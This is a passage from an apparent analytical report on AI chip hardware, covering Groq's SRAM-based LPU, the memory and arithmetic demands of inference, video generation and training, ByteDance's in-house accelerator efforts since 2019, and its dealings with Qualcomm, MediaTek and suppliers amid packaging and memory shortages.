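The American company Groq took a different approach to the memory problem. Its language processing unit (LPU) keeps the model in static random-access memory (SRAM), which is on the chip beside the arithmetic units. SRAM takes up far more space per bit than HBM, but it is much faster and takes less energy to read. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older manufacturing process, in which fetching a 64-bit number from outside the chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an arithmetic operation took only a few.

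Groq's compiler also schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, so the chip needs no hardware to schedule them as it runs, and its timing is very predictable. This suits agents, which make many short calls to a model one after another.

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, and it now sells a version called Groq 3. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. If the 20-billion-parameter model's layers were divided among Groq 3 chips that worked in turn, reading the parameters would take 0.13 milliseconds per token. Not counting the time to pass results between chips, that would allow 7,500 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 200 on the H20.

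But the model would fill at least 40 of the chips, with no room left for KV caches, while a single H20 holds it with 76 GB to spare. Patel and Singh report that serving a 70-billion-parameter model took about 576 of Groq's first chips, each with 230 MB of memory, in nine racks. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient for this reason, and note that both Groq and Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, later had to add external memory.

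Nvidia uses Groq 3 alongside GPUs, placing racks of 256 LPUs next to racks of Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle prefill and the KV cache, and the LPUs compute the remaining layers during decode. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the system had produced 3,400 tokens a second with Google's Gemma 4 31B and a context of 100,000 tokens. StorageReview points out that this result came from a private test system, while the competitors' figures came from services open to the public. The speed is still impressive, but it matters most to customers who will pay extra for fast answers. A free chatbot with very many users needs cheap tokens more than fast ones, which favours HBM and large batches.

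### Video and recommendations

A chip that is good value for Doubao may be poor value for Seedance. Video generators usually work by diffusion, which starts with noise and refines the whole clip over many passes instead of producing it piece by piece. Every pass applies the parameters to all parts of the clip, so the work resembles prefill. Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the one recent trend that increases only the demand for arithmetic.

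A hypothetical video model with 20 billion parameters might divide a clip into 50,000 tokens and refine it in 50 passes. Each pass would take 2,000 trillion operations, not counting the comparisons between tokens. An H20 would need at least 6.8 seconds per pass and more than five and a half minutes for the clip. An H100 would finish the clip in about 50 seconds. Reading the parameters takes only 5 milliseconds per pass on the H20, so faster memory would hardly help.

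Recommendation systems, which choose the next video in TikTok's feed, place different demands on a chip, which needs a large memory that handles many small reads well. These systems store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, video and other item. A table of a billion embeddings, each with 128 16-bit numbers, would take up 256 GB, more than the memory of two H20s. A single request might read only a few hundred embeddings, or about 100 kilobytes, from scattered places in the table. A big grid of multipliers is of little use for these lookups. Google adds processors called SparseCores to some TPUs for this work. Tom's Hardware lists them among the features of the TPU 8t but not of the 8i.

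The difference matters for ByteDance because the chip projects it described in 2024 were for recommendations and advertising. A chip that handled those tasks well might not be able to replace Nvidia's GPUs for running Doubao.

### Why training is harder to move

Training puts heavier demands on the links between chips than inference does. Two H20s running separate copies of a small, 20-billion-parameter model for different users don't need to exchange data. If they train the model together, they have to combine their corrections to all 20 billion parameters after every step. Training also takes more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the parameter's value, the corrections and running averages. This model would therefore take 320 GB, which requires at least four H20s instead of one. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and a fault in one can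 stop the whole job.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had to design its training around slow links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the H800's links within a server run at 400 GB per second, down from 900 in the H100. DeepSeek therefore avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications between chips during training, though it could do this selectively for inference. Inference on large models also needs fast links, but usually among far fewer chips.

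A second difficulty is that training needs more numerical precision than inference. A finished model often works well with its parameters rounded to 8 or even 4 bits. Training changes parameters by tiny amounts, and rounding can erase those changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 leaves it unchanged. Training systems avoid this by keeping some values in 32 bits, and TPUs add up their products in 32 bits even when the inputs have 16. A chip designed only for low-precision inference might lack fast hardware for 32-bit arithmetic. Small errors are also easier to catch in inference, because engineers can compare a new chip's answers with those of a GPU. In training, an error can build up over weeks.

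Researchers also keep changing their methods, while a chip's design is fixed once it is manufactured. A team testing new kinds of model wants hardware that can run an unfamiliar operation reasonably well right away, and GPUs are good at that. A company that runs one model for millions of people can justify months of work to make it fast on a particular chip. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are best suited to stable, high-volume work, and that GPUs remain the main hardware for training.

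Inference is not completely stable either. DeepSeek introduced a form of attention that shrinks the KV cache by roughly a factor of ten, which changes how much memory a chip should have. ByteDance has some protection against such surprises because it develops its own models and can plan them alongside the chip.

Training on other hardware is also possible. In December 2025, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, by the American think tank IFP, said that Chinese companies overwhelmingly trained their models on American chips, partly because Huawei's were less reliable in large clusters. A year later, ByteDance disclosed that it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. An inference chip can also do part of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, and generating those answers is ordinary inference. Tom's Hardware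 lists this step among the intended uses of the TPU 8i.

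## ByteDance's own AI accelerator, from 2019 to the 2026 tape-out

ByteDance set up its AI chip team in mid-2019 and planned from the start to build a specialised chip like Google's TPU. This account comes from a history of the project published in November by the Chinese business publication LatePost (晚点, 2026). The team began as one of three groups in a machine-learning systems department run by Guo Chuanxiong within AI Lab, ByteDance's research arm. Shi Yunfeng, who had joined ByteDance in 2018 after working for the chip companies MediaTek, Marvell and Huaxintong, ran the chip group.

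Other reports put the beginning later. Song's *ByteDance to design AI chips amid China's tech independence drive*, which appears to date from 2021, relayed a Chinese trade site's report that ByteDance had started developing AI and server chips based on Arm technology. The company had then been recruiting in Beijing and Shanghai for about a month. In July 2022 EqualOcean described a chip team that was more than a year old. Mo and colleagues trace the effort to "at least 2022", when hiring began in earnest. All these dates can be right if a small research group preceded large-scale recruitment. The most credible date for the accelerator is 2019, because 晚点 names the department and its managers, while the other reports cover ByteDance's chips in general.

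The team's place in the company changed several times. In 2020 ByteDance turned AI Lab from a research institute into a unit that supported its products. The head of the lab left that year, and other members of the systems department gradually followed. In 2022 Guo left, and ByteDance moved the chip team to Data, the division that runs its shared technology and infrastructure. Since February 2026, Shi's team and a separate CPU team under Yu Hongbin have reported directly to Yang, the head of Volcano Engine.

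ByteDance's reasons for wanting a chip changed too. A person close to the team told 晚点 that the company had originally pursued its own design partly to gain leverage in negotiations with suppliers. A chip can provide some leverage without being widely deployed if suppliers believe it could be. But as more people used Doubao and demand for inference grew, ByteDance began to want its chip to handle some of that inference.

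### Broadcom and TSMC in 2024

By June 2024 ByteDance was discussing an AI processor with Broadcom, an American company that designs chips with and for large customers. Fortune cited a person familiar with the talks, who described a purpose-built chip on a 5-nanometre process. The number names a manufacturing generation, and a lower one generally means more transistors fit in the same area. Reuters had already reported that TSMC would manufacture the chip, which would comply with American trade restrictions.

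Fortune and Reuters differed on how far the plan had advanced. Fortune's source said the companies had not reached a deal, whereas Mo and colleagues, referring back to the Reuters story in 2026, wrote that ByteDance "was working with" Broadcom. It is safer to treat the 5-nanometre chip as a proposal.

The same source told Fortune that Broadcom already supplied an older, 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. If so, ByteDance was using an accelerator from a supplier other than Nvidia well before SeedChip. The source did not say how many ByteDance had, or how much of the design was ByteDance's own. In March that year, Broadcom had told investors it had gained a new customer for its AI accelerators, but did not name the customer.

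Later in 2024, The Information reported on two ByteDance chip designs. ByteDance wanted TSMC to be mass-producing both by 2026, according to two people with direct knowledge of the matter. TweakTown's *TikTok parent company ByteDance to have 2 custom AI chips*, which summarises the story, adds that both were still at the design stage, one for training and the other for inference. ByteDance denied the report.

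Reuters and 晚点 did not mention the training chip in their 2026 accounts. ByteDance may have dropped it, or the original description may have been wrong. All the chips reported since then are for running models, so even if they succeeded completely, ByteDance would still depend on other companies' hardware for most of its training.

### SeedChip and the talks with Samsung

The name SeedChip comes from a Reuters story of 11 February 2026. Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing a chip for inference, negotiating with Samsung to manufacture it, and expecting samples by the end of March. ByteDance planned to produce at least 100,000 chips in 2026 and gradually increase production to as many as 350,000.

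The talks also covered memory chips, which Samsung makes and TSMC does not sell. A memory contract can matter as much as a manufacturing contract for an inference chip, and one source said that access to Samsung's memory made the deal especially attractive during a severe shortage.

ByteDance did not expect SeedChip to replace Nvidia in the short term. One source told Mo and colleagues that the company planned to spend more than 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) on AI-related procurement in 2026, with over half going to buying Nvidia chips and developing the in-house chip. The source did not say how much would go to each.

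A target of 100,000 chips was ambitious for a first large production run. Kunlunxin, the chip business of the Chinese search company Baidu, has sold accelerators for years and shipped 85,000 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC that 晚点 cites. ByteDance hoped to make more than that within nine months of receiving its first samples. It is unclear how much computing power ByteDance would have gained, because neither Reuters nor 晚点 gives SeedChip's memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed.

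It is still unclear whether Samsung made the chip. Samsung declined to comment in February, and 晚点 does not name a foundry. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs* says ByteDance started designing SeedChip with TSMC in 2024. That may be correct, or it may rest on an assumption that SeedChip is one of the two chips in The Information's story.

An advanced foundry usually needs about three months or more to turn a finished design into packaged samples. To deliver samples by the end of March, a foundry would have had to start around the beginning of the year, but ByteDance and Samsung were still negotiating in February. The talks may have been about mass production, with the samples made under a separate arrangement, or the March date may have been too optimistic.

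### The chip falls short

On 11 November 2026, 晚点 reported that the chip had completed tape-out that year but its performance had not met expectations. The team was already working on the next generation. Shi had submitted his resignation and was handing over his duties.

晚点 names two accelerators, Ada for Doubao and SeedChip for Seedance, but does not say which one fell short. The Chinese word for "chip" in that passage can be singular or plural, so either or both may have fallen short. TechNode's English summary mentions only one chip and gives neither name. Many English-language accounts use "SeedChip" for ByteDance's whole accelerator effort, so readers could easily attribute the poor result to the wrong design.

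Separate chips for the two products would make technical sense, since a TPU-type grid of multipliers suits Seedance's video generation better than Doubao's decode phase. But Reuters described SeedChip only as an inference chip, and 晚点 does not explain how the two designs differ.

The report gives no measurements. "Performance" could mean the chip's speed in laboratory tests, its speed on ByteDance's models or the work it does per watt, and the expectations could have been modest or very high. The chip may still be worth using if it reached 90% of an ambitious target, but probably not if it reached only 30%. 晚点's sources are anonymous, and the article includes no reply from ByteDance. Even so, the report is the best available evidence on the accelerator's progress because it describes a result, while earlier reports described plans.

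It also makes the February production target look unattainable. ByteDance had not deployed its own AI chips on a large scale by November, according to 晚点, and it had little reason to order 100,000 of a chip that disappointed it. Like the CPU, the successor may take 18 to 24 months to go from final design to mass production.

Shi had led the AI chip work since 2019, and 晚点 does not say that the chip's performance caused the departure. A person close to the team said that Shi understood the hardware and that the task was very hard. 晚点 also notes that Guo, the original head, came from networking and distributed computing, whereas the core teams of the Chinese GPU companies Moore Threads and MetaX came from Nvidia and AMD. The difference in background may have slowed ByteDance down, though Shi had worked at three chip companies and the team has had seven years to hire specialists.

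### From tape-out to deployment

After tape-out, the foundry makes masks, which carry the pattern of each layer, and uses them to build the chip on a silicon wafer. The Chinese word for tape-out, *liupian*, often includes trial production of the chip. That would explain how ByteDance could already judge the performance of a chip that had only "completed tape-out".

When samples arrive, engineers first check whether the chip works at all. They have already simulated the design, but simulation is slow. At 1,000 cycles per second, a simulation of a large chip needs eleven and a half days to reproduce one second of operation at 1 GHz. Some errors therefore appear only in the finished chip. Engineers can work around some of them in software, while others need changes to a few masks. A serious error can require a complete new set of masks, and every new attempt takes months.

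A chip can also calculate correctly but run more slowly than planned. If an accelerator designed for 1.5 GHz is stable only at 1.2 GHz, it loses 20% of its arithmetic speed, so a video that should take 40 seconds to generate takes 50. A chatbot's answers might hardly slow down, because the arithmetic units were waiting for memory anyway. A fault that reduced memory speed by 20% would make the chatbot's answers much slower but have little effect on video.

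The cost of each chip also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects are scattered at random, the share of chips without any is about e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A large accelerator might measure 8 square centimetres, and about 64 of them fit on a standard 12-inch wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the chips are free of defects, or 29 per wafer. With 0.2, the share drops to 20%, or 13 per wafer, so each good chip costs more than twice as much. Designers reduce the loss by including spare units, so they can switch off a damaged part and use the rest of the chip.

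The working chips still need packaging. A packaging company mounts each one beside its memory on a substrate, a layered board that carries power and signals between the chip and the server. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that ByteDance is competing for scarce substrates with the Chinese chip designers HiSilicon and Hygon and with packaging companies, and that it is preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030. That would be more than 60% of its reported budget for all AI procurement in 2026, so the figure may include other purchases or rest on very optimistic plans. The shortage itself is more plausible, and it could delay ByteDance's chips even if they work.

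### Software and the cost of switching

Even after all of this has gone well, software can hold back a chip. An AI model consists of operators, which are standard steps such as multiplying matrices or comparing the tokens in a text. Engineers have to write a version of each operator for the new chip, along with a compiler and software that connects the chip to the programs researchers use to build models. Nvidia's customers get most of this through its programming platform, CUDA, but an ASIC such as ByteDance's cannot simply use CUDA.

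A few missing operators can cancel out the advantage of a fast chip. For example, a model might take 100 milliseconds per step, including 5 milliseconds for one unusual operator. If the new chip doesn't support that operator, the server's CPU may have to run it. If the CPU is 20 times slower, the operator takes 100 milliseconds and the whole step takes 195, even though the rest of the model runs as fast as before.

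Teams were adapting operators for both Ada and SeedChip, with limited progress, when 晚点 published its report. Engineers can begin this work on a simulator, so it does not prove that ByteDance has working samples of both chips.

晚点 describes a problem of incentives at ByteDance. When the chip came back from the foundry, product teams urgently needed more computing power and had few people to spare for repeated tests of an immature chip, so buying GPUs was easier. But a chip that few teams use gets fewer fixes and less tuning, so it remains unattractive to the others. Google, Alibaba and Baidu had support from senior management when they introduced their own chips, and Google assigned a very large engineering team to the TPU's software. In 2025, Baidu built a cluster of 32,000 of its Kunlun P800 chips.

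Yang's direct control of the chip teams may help ByteDance here, since Volcano Engine is a large potential user. DeepSeek's work with Huawei's Ascend 950 chip shows what close work on software can achieve. DeepSeek updated its attention software for the chip on 26 November, and 吕 reports that the new version reached up to 425 trillion operations per second during prefill, about 98.5% of the hardware's peak. This is the best result for one operator, and a complete service would run less efficiently. Still, DeepSeek was a model developer willing to write code for a particular chip, and ByteDance's own chip team had trouble getting that kind of help.

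晚点 gives the software problems as a reason for the slow adoption of ByteDance's chips, but does not say that they caused the disappointing performance. An outsider can't tell whether the main fault lay in the design, the manufacturing or the software. The answer will affect the successor, because better software could improve the existing chip within months, while a mistake in the balance between memory and arithmetic would need a new design.

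### The Groq-like chip and InnoStar

ByteDance is also working on a different kind of inference chip. *China's ByteDance Developing New AI Chips Like Those from Nvidia Partner Groq*, a report in The Information, cites three people with knowledge of the project, who said the chip's structure would resemble that of Groq's language processing units, which keep a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself. ByteDance was working closely with InnoStar Semiconductor, a Chinese start-up, on how to build InnoStar's memory technology into the chip.

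Some later coverage attached these details to the server CPU. Digital Citizen's *ByteDance is reportedly developing custom AI CPUs* describes a CPU inspired by Groq's chips and designed for inference, with Arm and RISC-V as the two options. Tom's Hardware mentions InnoStar's memory in its article on the CPU. But Arm and RISC-V are options for the CPU, while The Information describes a chip that runs AI models. The confusion is understandable because 晚点 dates the InnoStar news to May 2026, the same month Mo and Potkin reported on the CPU.

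InnoStar, founded in 2019, develops resistive random-access memory (ReRAM). A ReRAM cell stores data as a level of electrical resistance, which a voltage pulse can change, and keeps the data when the power is off. ByteDance bought 9.5% of the company in March 2024 and became its third-largest shareholder. According to 晚点, ByteDance said at the time it wanted the memory for its Pico virtual-reality headsets.

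ReRAM is probably attractive for an AI chip because its cells can be much smaller than the SRAM cells in Groq's chips, so a chip might hold more of the model. But ReRAM is slower to write and wears out after a limited number of writes. This matters little for parameters, which change only when the operator installs a new model, but it makes ReRAM a poor place for the KV cache, which grows with every token. The chip would probably need another type of memory as well.

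Manufacturing may be the bigger obstacle. A person familiar with the project told 晚点 that InnoStar's latest sample combines many small chips into one large unit to put a great deal of computing in one place, much as Cerebras does with its wafer-sized chips. Cost and yield are both problems. With the current design, a 12-inch wafer provides enough usable chips for only about four accelerator cards.

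At that rate, 100,000 cards would take 25,000 wafers. The same number of cards using the large accelerator from the yield example would take about 3,400 wafers, at 29 good chips per wafer and one chip per card. Each InnoStar card would contain far more silicon and might do more work, but it would have to do about seven times as much to use the wafers equally well.

ByteDance has considered buying chip expertise as well as developing its own. Several people told 晚点 that ByteDance had planned for Picoheart, its in-house chip team, to absorb a chip project in which the company had invested. People inside the company at one point treated the merger as settled, but negotiations had not reached their final stage by November.

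## The companies that help design and manufacture the chips

ByteDance can own a chip's design and do much of the early work itself, but the later steps, including manufacturing, need factories and materials that only a few firms have, most of them in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### From architecture to tape-out

Engineers start designing a chip by choosing its architecture, including how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory to place beside them and how data will move between the two. ByteDance is well placed to make these choices because it knows its own models and how people use them.

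The next step is logic design, in which engineers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code that specifies what every circuit stores and calculates in each clock cycle. They simulate it to find errors, and a program then converts it into a network of billions of logic gates. ByteDance has the staff for this step, but it has to buy the design software, which comes mainly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Germany's Siemens.

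Few companies design every circuit on their chips. Designers license processor cores from Arm and finished blocks for standard jobs, such as controlling memory. For an accelerator, one of the hardest blocks to replace is the serialiser/deserialiser (SerDes), which combines many slow signals into one fast stream so that chips can exchange data over few wires. At its investor day in June, Qualcomm (2026) said its SerDes circuits ran at 224 gigabits per second. A chip with 64 such links could send about 1.8 terabytes a second. Even Google gets help with this part from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors. MediaTek designs the communication die for Google's Ironwood TPU, according to *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets* (Peddie, 2026).

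In physical layout, engineers place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them. Signals take longer to travel along longer wires. At 1.5 GHz a clock cycle lasts 0.67 nanoseconds, so if one signal needs 0.7 nanoseconds to reach its destination, the whole chip may have to run more slowly. ByteDance could do the layout itself or pay a specialist, but either way the layout fits only one foundry's manufacturing process. To move a finished design from TSMC to Samsung, ByteDance would have to redo the layout and replace any licensed blocks that exist only for TSMC's process.

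Companies that sell custom chips can join at almost any of these steps. Tony Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data-centre business, told investors that Qualcomm takes a customer's specifications and helps with the RTL code, or converts an existing design into chiplets. These are small pieces of silicon that work together in one package. Chiplets can reduce waste. At the lower defect rate in the earlier yield example, 82% of chiplets a quarter of the accelerator's size would have no defects, compared with 45% of full-size accelerators. But chiplets need extra circuits to communicate, and they are harder to package.

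### From wafer to finished chip

After tape-out, ByteDance depends on other companies for almost everything. It has no foundry, and when a foundry's order books are full, the foundry decides whose wafers to make first. Buying through a larger customer, such as Qualcomm, may help ByteDance get its chips made sooner. Qualcomm says it uses more than a million wafers a year on the most advanced processes and completes more than 75 tape-outs. At 29 good chips per wafer, as in the earlier example of a large accelerator, a million accelerators would take about 34,500 wafers, or less than 3.5% of Qualcomm's annual volume on those processes.

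An experienced partner may also save time. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said Qualcomm sometimes starts mass production as soon as TSMC has finished the masks, before anyone has tested a sample. This can save months, but every wafer is wasted if the design doesn't work. ByteDance's accelerator had disappointing results, so the company would be taking a large risk if it did the same with the successor.

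An accelerator with HBM then needs advanced packaging. The processor and its memory exchange data over thousands of wires too fine for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), usually mounts both on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that contains the wiring. An accelerator of 8 square centimetres with four memory stacks might need an interposer of 16 square centimetres, and about 30 of those fit on a 12-inch wafer. The packaging lines would therefore have to process roughly one interposer wafer for every wafer of accelerators.

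ByteDance also has to buy the HBM. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Manufacturers test chips before and after packaging. If a packaging company mounted untested accelerators with a yield of 45%, more than half of the finished packages would fail, and the expensive memory on them would be lost too. Even with tested parts, assembly causes some losses. If the processor and the four memory stacks each have a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 95% of the packages work. ByteDance can write many of the tests and run the last ones in its own servers, but it normally has to pay a specialist for the earlier tests.

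### What Qualcomm is doing for ByteDance

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had agreed to supply ByteDance with millions of ASICs for its AI agent software. According to Singh's *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*, the deal would also help ByteDance turn a chip it had already designed into one ready for production. Quartz attributes this second claim to a separate source. Qualcomm declined to comment to Bloomberg, ByteDance did not reply, and Reuters could not verify the story.

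Four weeks later, Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance, sources say* gave a more cautious account, citing four people who described negotiations rather than a deal. Three said the outcome was uncertain and that ByteDance could choose other partners. Two said the chips would partly use technology from AlphaWave, the connectivity company that Qualcomm bought in 2025 and the source of its SerDes circuits. One said the talks concerned video processing units, with mass production possibly starting by the end of 2026. On 29 June Chen reported a third form of cooperation, in which Qualcomm was helping with the server CPU and with access to a foundry.

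The accounts may concern different chips. ByteDance could have agreed to buy one kind of ASIC in May while still negotiating the design of another in June. But Reuters wrote that ByteDance would become an early customer of Qualcomm's design services if the talks succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that Qualcomm had already agreed to prepare a ByteDance design for production, unless the two newsrooms meant different things by "design services".

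If the Reuters source was right about the timetable, most of the video chip's design must already have existed, because nobody can start designing a complex chip in June and mass-produce it by December. That would match Bloomberg's description of a finished in-house design. ByteDance has had a video chip since 2023, so the design could plausibly be its successor. However, Bloomberg's sources linked the purchase to AI agents, which have little need for video compression.

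During 2026 Qualcomm itself gave several updates on its custom-chip business, without naming ByteDance:

- On 29 April, before any of these reports, Qualcomm (2026) said that a custom-chip project for a leading hyperscaler, meaning a very large data-centre operator, was on track.
- On 24 June it told investors that it had won two such customers, both "global hyperscalers". It expected more than $1 billion from each in its 2027 fiscal year, which runs from about October 2026 to September 2027, and $5 billion from all its data-centre products.
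- On 29 July Amon said that wafer production had begun for both projects and that revenue would start in the December quarter. The transcript is in Statementdog's *高通 (QCOM) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026).
- In early November the company kept its $5 billion target, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026).

ByteDance could be one of the two customers, since the dates fit and its data centres are large enough. Amazon is another obvious candidate. Lilly (2026) reported in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips* that Amazon committed in September to buying up to $60 billion of hardware through 2036, in an agreement covering custom accelerators. It is also unclear whether Qualcomm would call ByteDance a hyperscaler. The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* puts ByteDance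 outside that group.

Qualcomm's forecast also gives some reason to doubt that most of the chips are large accelerators. If ByteDance is one of the two customers, it must account for less than $4 billion of the $5 billion, because the other accounts for more than $1 billion. Two million chips delivered in that year would then cost less than $2,000 each, a very low price for a large accelerator with HBM. Either the deliveries will take several years or most of the chips are smaller and cheaper, as video processors would probably be. The Next Web expects deliveries to increase through 2026 and 2027, which gives the first explanation only limited support.

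As ByteDance's partner on the CPU, Qualcomm can offer experience with phone and PC processors, but it has no current server CPU. It plans to launch its own, the C1000, in mid-2028. ByteDance hopes to start mass production of its chip in the second half of 2027, so Qualcomm could become a competing supplier within a year of that.

The evidence supports some cooperation on at least one chip. Bloomberg is the only source for the reported purchase of millions of ASICs, a claim it repeated in October when it reported on ByteDance's talks with MediaTek.

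### The talks with MediaTek

On 15 October Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was close to an agreement to buy data-centre chips from MediaTek. *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres* (Manoj, 2026) says that Reuters could not immediately verify this either. The fullest summary, *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (DoNews, 2026), says that MediaTek would supply custom ASICs, but the quantity is undecided. ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest ASIC customer after Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Bloomberg, ByteDance is turning to MediaTek because it cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei and other Chinese suppliers cannot fully meet its needs.

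No outlet appears to have reported a signed agreement by early December. On 4 December, Peddie still described Google's TPU programme as the centre of MediaTek's ASIC business.

MediaTek has good reason to want another large customer, because relying on Google for nearly all of its 2027 ASIC revenue would be risky. For that year it is aiming for 10% to 15% of a market that its chief executive, Rick Tsai, puts at $70 billion to $80 billion, or $7 billion to $12 billion in revenue. That is at least 2.8 times its 2026 target, which Peddie gives as $2.5 billion and Bloomberg put at about $2 billion in October.

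Nvidia would still share in the profits if ByteDance made a deal with MediaTek. In September Nvidia announced that it would invest $3.5 billion in MediaTek, about 1.7% of the company's market value of roughly $210 billion. That is too small a share to give Nvidia control.

The reports do not say whether MediaTek would design a new chip or manufacture one that ByteDance has already designed. A new accelerator begun in late 2026 would be unlikely to reach mass production before 2028. A chip with an existing design could be ready sooner, but ByteDance probably would not want to order large numbers of the accelerator that fell short this year.

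### Buying a chip, ordering one and owning the design

News reports often use "ASIC" and "custom chip" for arrangements that leave ByteDance with very different rights.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the chip does | Could ByteDance move it to another supplier? | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance buys a supplier's own product, such as Qualcomm's planned AI250 accelerator | The supplier | No | Installed chips keep working, but deliveries and possibly software updates stop |
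| A supplier designs a chip to ByteDance's order | Mostly ByteDance, through its specifications | Only if the contract gives it the design files and the right to use the supplier's circuit blocks | ByteDance keeps the specifications but may need a new design |
| ByteDance owns the design and pays for help with production | ByteDance | Yes, after replacing some blocks and redoing the layout | Production stops until another partner has adapted the design |

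Buying a finished product is the fastest option and requires the fewest engineers, but ByteDance would depend on Qualcomm for future versions of the AI250 and much of its software, as it depends on Nvidia for GPUs.

A custom chip can fit ByteDance's models better, but ByteDance's control over the design depends more on the contract than on whose name is on the chip. For example, if Qualcomm wrote half of the RTL code and supplied the SerDes, ByteDance could own the specifications and still be unable to give the design to MediaTek.

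Google developed its TPU with Broadcom and later brought in MediaTek. Because Google owns the architecture, it can divide the work between the two companies and compare their prices. The finished in-house design that Bloomberg reported in May would put ByteDance in a similar position if the chip performs well. Google has spent more than a decade building the engineering teams that make this arrangement possible.

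Outside help with chips may be moderately priced for now. Qualcomm expects its first data-centre products to earn a much lower gross margin than its other chips, lowering the chip division's overall margin by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, according to Statementdog's summary of the July call. Early customers may have negotiated good terms, but the start-up costs of a new business could also explain the low margin.

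### Shortages of wafers, packaging and memory

Even Qualcomm could not get all the supplies it needed in 2026. In July its finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, said that supply constraints would leave it with much less than the 20% share it had expected in the next iPhone. He also reported higher costs for wafers, assembly, testing, advanced packaging and memory. Qualcomm was raising its prices by double-digit percentages in most markets and forecast that its chip division's pre-tax margin would fall from 26% to between 23% and 25% in the following quarter.

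Amon said that Qualcomm had secured the capacity and memory to meet its forecast of $5 billion in data-centre revenue for fiscal 2027. If that forecast includes ByteDance's orders, the supply of its first chips should be fairly safe. Larger orders would compete with Amazon's. Spread evenly over ten years, Amazon's $60 billion would be $6 billion a year, more than Qualcomm's entire data-centre forecast for fiscal 2027.

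Packaging is probably a tighter limit than wafers. Phone processors do not use CoWoS or HBM, so Qualcomm's million wafers a year give it little claim on either. Peddie writes that packaging capacity limits every supplier of AI ASICs and that TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains tight. ByteDance would also face the substrate shortage.

MediaTek's second option is Intel's EMIB technology, which places small silicon bridges in the substrate only where two chips connect, instead of putting an interposer under all of them. MediaTek confirmed in August that it would use EMIB-T, a version Intel built for the next generation of HBM. A customer short of CoWoS capacity could then have Intel package its chips, but would still need the HBM.

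Qualcomm wants to avoid both HBM and the interposer. Its high-bandwidth compute (HBC) design stacks ordinary memory chips directly on top of the circuits that process their data, so data travels only a very short distance. Qualcomm says this provides six times as much bandwidth per watt as HBM and works with standard packaging. It had taped out the first HBC chip by late July, and the AI250, which will use the technology, is due in mid-2027. Amon has said that Qualcomm will offer versions of all its data-centre products that meet American limits on sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (2026). HBC could help ByteDance avoid the shortages of both HBM and interposers. But in July Qualcomm had yet to demonstrate HBC's performance on a finished chip, and stacked memory also needs scarce memory wafers.

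### One foreign supplier or several

Critics can argue that ByteDance's strategy replaces one foreign supplier with several. Nvidia sells a finished product and deals with TSMC and the memory makers itself. To make its own accelerator, ByteDance might need American design software, Qualcomm's circuit blocks, TSMC's wafers and packaging, and Korean memory, and losing any one of them could stop production. The Next Web similarly writes that the Qualcomm deal leaves ByteDance dependent on Western chip technology.

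Having two design partners helps only if they are unlikely to fail at the same time. As a hypothetical example, if each supplier had a 2% chance of dropping ByteDance for its own reasons in a given year, and there were an 8% chance that a new American rule would stop all such suppliers at once, ByteDance would have about a 10% chance of losing its supply with one supplier and still about an 8% chance with two. Qualcomm and MediaTek do share this kind of risk, because American rules can restrict Qualcomm directly and MediaTek through TSMC. A shortage at TSMC would also affect both companies.

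The case for several suppliers is stronger on price and delivery. According to DoNews, ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026 and perhaps $100 billion in 2027. Qualcomm and MediaTek are both trying to depend less on phones, so each has a reason to offer good terms to win a customer this large. If one of them is late or raises its prices, ByteDance can give more of the next order to the other.

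Splitting orders gives ByteDance bargaining power but adds software work. Each chip needs its own adapted software, and 晚点 found that ByteDance was already short of people to do that work. ByteDance also uses fewer of each chip, so it has less reason to spend months making that chip's software faster.

Using two suppliers seems worthwhile if both can build the same ByteDance design, or if their chips do separate jobs, such as video and inference. Two unrelated accelerators for the same job would be harder to justify. To be safer from a political cut-off, ByteDance would need a supply chain outside American reach, including a Chinese foundry and Chinese memory. Neither Qualcomm nor MediaTek can provide that.

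## The American and Chinese rules that limit ByteDance's choices

American law can stop ByteDance from getting a chip even if no American company designed or made it. TSMC and Samsung use American equipment and software in their factories, so the US government applies its export rules to the advanced AI chips they make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences.

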